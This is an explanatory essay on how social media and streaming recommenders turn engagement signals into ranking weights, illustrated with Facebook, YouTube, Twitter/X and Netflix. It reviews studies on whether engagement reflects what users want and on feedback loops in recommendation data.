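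### YouTube and watch time

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 changed what its system predicted. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking model that estimated how long a person would watch a video if the site showed it to them.

Suppose 10% of people who see a video's misleading thumbnail click on it, but they stop watching after 30 seconds. The expected watch time is 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds per person who sees the thumbnail. If 4% click on a video with an accurate thumbnail and watch for five minutes, its expected watch time is 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds. The misleading video would rank higher by clicks, but lower by expected watch time.

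YouTube said it wanted to reward videos that people watched. It also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of search and recommendations, described this in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). Goodrow argued that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. He was assuming that people who watch for longer are happier, and YouTube later added surveys to check this.

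Some staff worried about what the system was promoting. Mark Bergen reported in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, 2019) that Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer, had proposed before leaving in 2016 that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules, while leaving them on the site. YouTube rejected the idea but adopted a similar policy in January 2019.

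### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it.

Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021), used leaked documents to show how engineers turned this goal into weights. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were. The documents also revealed a commercial motive, since comments and other interactions had been declining during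 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had changed what they posted in response to the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. A party has little reason to invent such an unflattering estimate about itself.

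Staff also objected to a part of the formula that favoured posts likely to set off long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for civic and health information in 2020. When staff suggested going further, Zuckerberg didn't want to launch the change if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo. The company had introduced that measure to make Facebook healthier, but used it to reject a change that staff thought would have the same effect.

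Emoji reactions provide a clearer test of a single weight. Merrill and Oremus, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post, 2021), found that Facebook began counting each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It cut the angry face to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, and in September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and they were just as active as before.

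Meta's *Ranking and content* now describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts they "find valuable". Engineers still have to turn that goal into predictions and weights, as they did with "meaningful social interactions".

### The weights Twitter published

Twitter said it wanted to show people the best of what was happening in the world, and the algorithm it released in 2023 gave unusually precise evidence of how it tried to do this. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author responded to counted as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists a lower figure for a reply, 13.5, probably because Twitter changed its weights file once after the release, a change mentioned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm.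 What does it tell us?* Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the negative weights.

The table compares the revised 2023 weights with the August 2026 weights, which Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists in full.

| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
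| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for some friends' posts) |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | Not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | Not interested −43.2, mute −58.8, block −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights depend partly on how common each response is, so they aren't a direct measure of how much the company valued it. According to Twitter's documentation, its engineers originally set the weights so that each response contributed about equally to the average score, which meant giving rare responses larger weights. They then adjusted the weights to improve the platform's measures of success. The weights in the 2026 code likewise reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it, according to comments in the code.

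In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár and other Twitter researchers tested how ranking changed the feed in an experiment with about two million users. They found that ranking boosted right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

Replies caused a different problem, because people also reply to posts that make them angry. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the company had noticed that its algorithm was missing data about mutual follows. Users were seeing fewer replies from friends, which left the reply section "feeling more like a battleground", according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). X responded by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other. A friend's post that Maya was likely to reply to could now outrank a stranger's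 provocative post.

By August, Bier had left the job and was more explicit. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said X had given friends' posts a "15x boost" and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a fourfold increase in one weight, and Bier's statement didn't explain how X had measured the fall in ragebait. A little outside evidence suggests that the mix of posts changed. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) checked 300 items in the blogger's own feed after the change and found that 37% came from followed accounts, up from 27% in April. But that was one person's feed, and X may have changed other things in between.

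X has kept adjusting the formula. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, used AI to read each release of the code and found that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. The weight for a like also rose, to 0.708, so "not interested" went from counting 86 times as much as a like to 79 times as much. X also started labelling posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because its final switch isn't in the public code.

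### A new model with the same aim

The 2026 releases also replaced the model that makes the predictions. Twitter's older system relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed by hand, such as measures of how often two people interacted. The new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer learns how much each part of a sequence matters for interpreting the others, and here the sequence is the viewer's past actions. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explains that the design was adapted for recommendation from Grok-1, a language model released by Elon Musk's company xAI. X uses the adapted model to make its predictions and doesn't ask a chatbot which posts Maya would enjoy.

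The company says in the project's documentation, quoted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This applies to the model's inputs. The August code still contains plenty of human decisions, including the weights, the discount for strangers and the limits on repeated authors. The transformer also still predicts engagement, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes, so the objective didn't change much.

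Replacing hand-written rules with a trained model makes the system harder to inspect. Leibniz-HBI argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that biases once visible in the code are now inside the model, which has learned from posts that attracted attention. This is plausible given how X trains the model, but the institute can't check it by reading the code. According to *What's missing* (2026), X withheld the live model's trained parameters, the instructions for its content-labelling system and several cut-off values. The Knight Institute's analysis of the 2023 release made the related point that different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data.

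Comparing real feeds can reveal effects that are hard to find in code. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed Twitter feeds from February 2023, a month before the first release of Twitter's ranking code. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179.

In October 2026, Musk announced two further changes. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, published by Tom's Guide, reported that X would rely less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. The December code that Mick examined still gave weights to predicted responses, so X had not abandoned engagement-based ranking.

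### Generative recommenders and language models

A conventional ranker scores one candidate at a time. Generative recommenders instead treat a person's history as a sequence and learn to predict what comes next, much as a language model continues a sentence.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version at Meta with an architecture called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units). Its input alternates between items and actions: video 1, liked; video 2, skipped; video 3, and so on. For ranking, the model predicts the action that will follow an item. For retrieval, it predicts the next item the person will respond to positively. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In live tests, it raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% compared with Meta's existing ranker. Despite the new architecture,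 Meta still trained the model to predict actions and judged it by engagement.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou replaced most of the pipeline with one model. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that gives each video a short code, with similar videos sharing parts of their codes. The model then generates the codes of the videos to recommend, instead of collecting thousands of candidates and ranking them separately.

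OneRec changed the training objective more than HSTU did. The model first learns to predict the videos that people watched. Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces recommendations and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The rewards still come mostly from engagement. The main one comes from another neural network that predicts responses such as long views and likes and learns how to combine them for each user, so engineers no longer have to set a fixed weight for every response, although they still choose which responses count. The system handled about a quarter of requests when Kuaishou published the report, and it increased time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on a lighter version.

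Language models can also rank items. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models a written history and a list of candidates, then prompted them to rank the candidates. The models had some ability to do this without special training, but they often failed to use the order of events in the history. They also favoured popular items, and an item's position in the list affected where they ranked it.

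*360Brew* (Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 150-billion-parameter language model that LinkedIn trained specifically for recommendation. The model reads a text description of a member, their past activity and a candidate item, then predicts whether the member will take an action such as liking a post or applying for a job. In tests on past data, it matched or beat LinkedIn's specialised models on many tasks. Like earlier ranking models, it was trained to predict members' actions. A company could also use a language model to rank for a different goal described in words, such as preferring civil discussion, but it would have to choose to do so.

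Companies change many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much engagement newer models add. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated this for Netflix with a model of two million users' choices. They calculated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, by 12% if it recommended by popularity, and by 16% if it recommended at random. Several of the researchers worked for Netflix, and the figures come from simulations. The model's predictions did match fairly well the results of a real experiment that changed how often Netflix recommended different kinds of title.

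### How A/B tests choose the changes

Companies usually run an A/B test before adopting a new weight or model. The test lasts days or weeks and tracks measures such as time spent, replies and the number of days people open the app. If the main measures rise and nothing else gets noticeably worse, the company usually launches the change.

Engineers can try hundreds of combinations of weights and keep whichever one raises time spent, even if nobody intended to promote the posts that raise it. The measures they choose for comparing these combinations therefore influence the feed as much as the value model does.

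This process is good at finding small, fast gains. Suppose a company launches 20 changes that each raise time spent by 0.3%. Together they raise it by about 6%. If each change also lowers people's satisfaction by 0.1%, every test may miss the loss, but the total is about 2%. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Netflix's retention tests would need about eight million members per group instead of two million.

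Some effects also take longer to appear than most tests last. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied this with adverts on Google's search pages. Showing more adverts raised revenue at first, but people who saw poor ones gradually learned to ignore adverts. To measure this, the researchers showed two groups different adverts for months, then showed both the same ones and compared how often they clicked. Google used the results to justify halving the number of adverts on mobile searches.

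Facebook saw a similar reversal with notifications. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Meta's analysts, describes an experiment in which sending fewer notifications initially reduced use of the app, so a two-week test would have favoured sending more. The loss shrank over time, and after about a year the users who received fewer notifications were using the app more than the comparison group.

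A longer test doesn't help if the change works through other people. *Producer Engagement* reports a platform experiment that increased the engagement some users received on their posts. Most of them didn't noticeably change their behaviour, but some spent much more time on the platform and posted more. When a company tests a new ranking formula on 1% of viewers, authors receive almost the same engagement as before and have little reason to post differently. They respond after the launch, when the formula applies to everyone. A small test of viewers would have missed effects like the Polish party's move towards negative posts.

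Companies can use early measures known to predict later ones. Zielnicki and colleagues, for instance, treat engagement and variety in viewing as proxies for retention at Netflix. But a proxy that worked for past changes may fail for a new one, particularly one that leads to more viewing that people later regret.

Another safeguard is a holdout, a group that keeps the old system for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Twitter's two-million-user experiment used a group that had stayed on the chronological feed. Comparing the two groups can show slow changes in the people who use a ranked feed, but people in the holdout still read posts by authors who have adapted to the ranking.

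## Does engagement show what people want?

Companies that rank posts by predicted clicks, replies and watching time assume that people engage more with what they want more of. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. If the two agree, a feed that raises engagement also gives people what they want. If they differ, someone has to decide which is the better evidence of what people want.

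### The case for trusting behaviour

Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, too many to look through in an evening. Recommendations spare members much of that searching, and members who find them useless can ignore them or cancel. Watching also takes time, so someone who spends an hour and a half on a documentary gives stronger evidence of liking documentaries than someone who only claims to love them.

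Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average member watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were more likely to watch them anyway. Only 7% came from putting the title on the screen, although this alone roughly tripled an average member's chance of watching. The other 42% arose because the people Netflix picked responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average member would have.

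Better matching also spread viewing over more titles. A standard index of concentration would be 37.5% higher if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation and 42.5% higher if it recommended by popularity. Moderately popular titles gained most from targeting, probably because many people would like them but might not find them.

All of this evidence describes what people watch. The model counts a member as engaged on any day they watch something for a set number of minutes. Members pay a flat fee, so prices don't show how much they value each title. Zielnicki and colleagues think higher retention should reflect some benefit to members, but they "refrain from making precise claims" about the size of that benefit because a recommendation can change someone's choice in several ways, not all equally good for the viewer.

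*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* uses an experiment in which a large online retailer compared personalised product rankings with a bestseller-based ranking that was the same for everyone. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more, probably because the products they came across were more worth looking at. Because the products had prices, the researchers could then use a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. They found that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially.

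This is better evidence of a benefit than viewing figures, since people tend to think before they spend money. But the estimate still depends on inferring what shoppers value from what they choose, which is less reliable on a feed, where the next item is free and may play automatically.

### How a longer visit can be a worse one

Suppose Maya views ten items on feed A, and each leaves her 0.1 units worse off than she would have been without it. On feed B she views only two items, but each leaves her 1 unit better off. In total, feed A makes her 1 unit worse off and feed B makes her 2 units better off, yet a company that counted items viewed in an A/B test would launch feed A.

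Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a sensible person could keep scrolling through feed A. They compare it to a party where a guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine.

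One model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing the impulsive self's habits.

Let p be the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Items it wants are worth v on average, and each item uses up time worth w. In this basic version of the model:

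average number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average welfare = (v − w) ÷ (1 − q) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items Maya wants and the second covers those she scrolls through after she has had enough. With v = 1.5 and w = 1, the results are:

| | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive self | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Somewhat compulsive feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | +1.5 |
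| Very compulsive feed | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Somewhat compulsive feed that stays interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | +4.0 |

Longer visits mean happier users when users have no impulsive self, but otherwise it depends on why the visits got longer. Compared with the second row, Maya is better off in the fourth and worse off in the third, but a company that measures only the length of visits would see both changes as improvements.

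The third row also shows why a heavy user might suddenly quit. Once the average visit leaves Maya worse off, her reflective self stops opening the app. A company could make its feed steadily more compulsive, watch engagement rise with every change, and then lose some of its most active users.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in their model wants only to make people happy, and it fails because it misreads their behaviour. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks that a moment's fun has value in itself would judge the third row less harshly.

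### Temptation and the alternatives

Recommending what people would value most on reflection can fail, because they may choose something more tempting instead. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give an example in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

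In their model, each item has some enrichment, which is the value a person gets from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. Here are some invented values for Maya on an evening when λ is 0.3:

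| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Reality show | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, Maya scrolls on her phone instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the drama, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the drama and the reality show, she picks the reality show and gets 2. The best recommendation also depends on what else she could be doing. Suppose the alternative is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Studying has a choice score of only 3.7, so she would watch even the documentary instead, and the service should recommend nothing.

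Anwar and colleagues tested a recommender based on this model in simulations and on film ratings from MovieLens. It outperformed recommenders that treated choices as fully reliable evidence of what people want and ones based only on enrichment. But nobody can observe enrichment or temptation directly, so the result depends on how well the model's assumptions describe real viewers. Anwar and colleagues also think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people have consumed a post almost as soon as they see it.

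### Actual and ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommendations based on actual and ideal preferences. They first asked 898 participants how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained a model to predict each answer. A new group of 6,488 people then reacted to 42 posts, and each person received one recommended article. The researchers chose it in one of three ways: at random, by predicted actual preference, or by predicted ideal preference. Everyone eventually read the article, whether or not they had wanted to.

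Both personalised groups rated their recommendations higher than the random group did on every measure, which supports the case for personalisation. The comparison between the two was more mixed. These are the results for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed, with ratings out of 7:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
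| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. Clicks correctly indicated what people would enjoy, but they were a worse guide to what people would later be glad to have read.

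People also said they would pay more for the service based on ideal preferences and be more willing to return to it, but they never had to do either. The difference in willingness to return was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

### What Twitter's users thought of their feeds

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranked feed than with the chronological one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked whether users also preferred the tweets in the ranked feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts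 each person followed.

Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person. For each tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the tweet's leaning and hostility, and said whether it changed how they felt about each side.

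The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the author's political opponents appeared in 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.24 SD. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). These were reactions to single tweets and may not lead to a lasting change in attitudes.

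The ranked feed's overall advantage of 0.06 SD is tiny, given how simple the alternative was. For political tweets, users were less satisfied with the feed ranked by Twitter's predictions than with a list made without any.

Readers felt slightly happier after seeing ranked tweets, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since Twitter tests its changes partly by whether users come back.

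Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It also had fewer partisan tweets and less hostility, but nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the other side. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

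The researchers avoided this problem with a small change to the feed. When several tweets had the same score, they chose those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

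The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring. The results also cover only one moment. The chronological feed doesn't purely reflect people's own choices, because users often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. GPT-4's labels for the tweets showed similar patterns of anger and hostility, so participants' political views probably don't explain those results.

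### Values and replies on X

The Twitter audit didn't identify which kinds of engagement made the ranking depart from what people wanted. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that replies are largely responsible. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

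People's ranking of the 19 values had a correlation of 0.30 with how common each value was in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that X's ranking boosted, the correlation was −0.15. X's ranking favoured posts about security, tradition and following rules over posts about caring and dependability.

The results differed by party and by type of engagement:

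| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values boosted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things they agreed with, but their replies had little relation to their values. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, yet in 2023 Twitter weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like. If Democrats often reply to posts to argue with them, a model trained to predict replies will show them more such posts. The most popular posts on X were closer to Republicans' values, which may be why Republicans were less affected.

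A second study by the same team also found a gap between the parties, with a correlation of 0.04 for Republicans and −0.20 for Democrats. The explanation is less certain than the gap. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the explanation, and Epstein told 404 Media that the party difference might reflect how much right-wing content X carries or how partisans react to opponents. The data predate X's decision in July 2026 to give more weight to replies between friends.

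Stanford's summary of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the finding, because likes and reposts, which matched people's values, were much more common than replies. The study gives a reason to distrust replies, a heavily weighted signal, and some reason to trust likes and reposts.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and software re-ranked the feeds to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. But the re-ranking favoured posts that expressed values strongly, and people also want posts that may express none, such as jokes or football scores.

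### Are people's answers any better?

Defenders of engagement as a measure of what people want can reply that surveys are unreliable too. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and on real platforms few respond.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce the first problem in a study of young American adults. Participants spent one minute with a mock feed of eight news posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them, according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources significantly more.

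The study can't show how common this mismatch is. The researchers wanted to interview people with the mismatch, so they excluded four people without it, and the final sample was only 20. Their criterion was also easy to meet. Half the posts in the mock feed were low-quality, and the researchers counted someone as inconsistent if they engaged with a type of low-quality post after giving it one coin or none, when an even split would have given each post 1.25.

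In the interviews, participants used 15 posts to build a feed for a fictional user, so that they wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. They also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, unlike the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences. One possible reason is that these participants were choosing for someone else. This may make people less defensive, but it also encourages them to choose what they think is good for others.

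However, wanting to look good doesn't fully explain people's answers. If that had been the Twitter users' main motive, they would probably have rejected attacks on the other side as well as attacks on their own. Khambatta's participants also admitted that they enjoyed the articles chosen by actual preference more. Their claim that the other articles left them better off is easier to doubt, because people know that financial advice is supposed to be good for them.

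Low response rates are harder to deal with. Researchers can pay people to rate every post they see, but a platform that asks its users to do this will mostly hear from the few who feel like answering. YouTube predicts the missing survey answers from the ones it receives, so any bias in those carries over to the predictions. A platform could instead ask people once about their general values. That takes less effort, but a general question isn't about any particular post, and probably makes it easier to give an idealised answer.

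Even an honest rating may partly reflect temptation. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a tempting film gets a higher rating than its enrichment alone would justify. They assume only that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it.

### Which disagreements are informative?

Some gaps between what people say and do are poor evidence that engagement is a misleading measure of what people want. Netflix members who gave documentaries five stars and then watched silly films may have been right both times, because they rated the documentaries on quality but chose films that suited them when they were tired that evening. An unwatched film on someone's list is also weak evidence, because adding it takes little effort.

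When people's engagement disagrees with what they say they want, the disagreement is more informative if they are judging an item they have just seen instead of describing their tastes in general. It also helps if they judge an alternative for comparison. Twitter users who rated two feeds slightly preferred the ranked one overall and disliked its choices only on politics. If they simply liked to complain, they would have rated both feeds poorly, so the problem probably lies in how the system selected political tweets.

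Different kinds of behaviour can also suggest conflicting preferences, and people giving respectable answers in surveys can't explain this. People repost what they agree with but often reply to what they disagree with. They may click on a misleading thumbnail and leave after 30 seconds, or use an app more after a year of receiving fewer notifications. In each case, a company can find the conflict in its own data.

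Some people regret scrolling every night and open the app again the next day, and it is hard to tell whether they want to use it. In Kleinberg's model, their return is good evidence that the visits are worthwhile, because the model assumes that people decide on reflection whether to open the app and correctly predict what will follow. If they instead open it out of habit, or keep believing they will stop after five minutes, their return is not good evidence that they want to use it.

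## What happens when a system learns from behaviour it has shaped?

People can only respond to what a system shows them. Their responses become training data, so the data favour whatever the system showed, and the next version is more likely to show it again. This feedback loop makes behaviour a weaker guide to what people want. For example, a video may have few clicks because few people saw it. Researchers have measured parts of the loop on live platforms, but most claims about its long-run effects come from simulations.

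### How a small lead grows

Suppose two equally good videos, A and B, appear in a list that the software orders by total clicks. By chance, A has 6 clicks and B has 5. Of the people who see the list, 10% click on whichever video comes first. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives an approximation of real click rates in which the item at rank n gets n^−0.8 times as many clicks as the first. At rank 2 that is about 57%, so 5.7% of people click on the second video.

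| People who have seen the list | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 62 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1,006 | 575 | 431 |

Someone who read the clicks as votes would conclude that people clearly prefer A, or that they clearly prefer B if B had started with the extra click. A's share of the clicks levels off at about 64% because everyone still sees both videos. If the screen had room for only one, B would get no further clicks, and the system would never collect the data to show that B was just as good.

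The example combines two biases. Position bias means that people are more likely to click on higher-ranked items even when these aren't the most relevant, as *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items because they have far more of the past interactions it learns from. This can be useful when it helps a good item reach more people. But according to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

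### A sleep campaign that kept people up

A temporary change to ranking can have lasting effects, as an experiment on a large short-video platform shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

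Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending related videos afterwards.

Random assignment shows that the campaign increased use. The reason is less certain, because the campaign may also have changed what people wanted to watch or got them into the habit of staying up. But the platform's records show that the mix of recommended videos changed too, which supports the idea that the system learned from the campaign. In this case, new data may have corrected an error in the system's predictions, although use rose when the campaign was meant to reduce it.

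### Correcting for what people saw

Engineers can reduce these biases with inverse propensity weighting. An item's propensity is the chance that a person notices it, which is usually higher near the top of a list. The method counts each click as 1 ÷ propensity. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes how this gives more weight to clicks on items that people were less likely to notice.

Say 1,000 people see a list with video A in first place and video B in tenth:

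| | Chance that a person notices it | Clicks | Weight of each click | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.8 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Video B | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 150 |

Video A got more clicks, but a larger share of the people who noticed video B clicked on it (15%, compared with 10% for A). The corrected totals estimate how many clicks each video would have received if all 1,000 people had noticed it.

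*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) shows that the same method works for ratings. A one-star song on LaunchCast had a 1.4% chance of being rated, so each recorded one-star rating would count about 71 times, and the 7 in the earlier example would stand for about 500 songs.

These corrections are accurate only if the propensities are. If 40% of people actually notice the video in tenth place, B's corrected total should be 75, and A is the better video. A platform can estimate the effect of position by occasionally shuffling its results. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) found that its version of the correction could tolerate some errors in the propensities. But *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called checking propensities an open problem in more complex cases, such as when a system decides which items people see at all.

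Weighting also can't help an item that nobody saw, because it has no clicks to weight. If people have a 1% chance of noticing an item, weighting counts a single accidental click as 100. A platform therefore has to show some items it is unsure about, as X does when it puts a post few people have seen into someone's feed.

The feedback loop can mislead researchers too. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on past data favour recommenders similar to the one that was running when people made their choices, because its recommendations influenced those choices.

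### Do recommenders concentrate attention on a few items?

A recommender can make each person's viewing less varied while making the group's viewing more varied. Suppose four people all watch the same four hits: a comedy, a thriller, a drama and a documentary. Each person watches four genres, but together they watch only four titles. If a recommender then finds each person four titles in their favourite genre, each person watches only one genre, but together they may watch 16 different titles.

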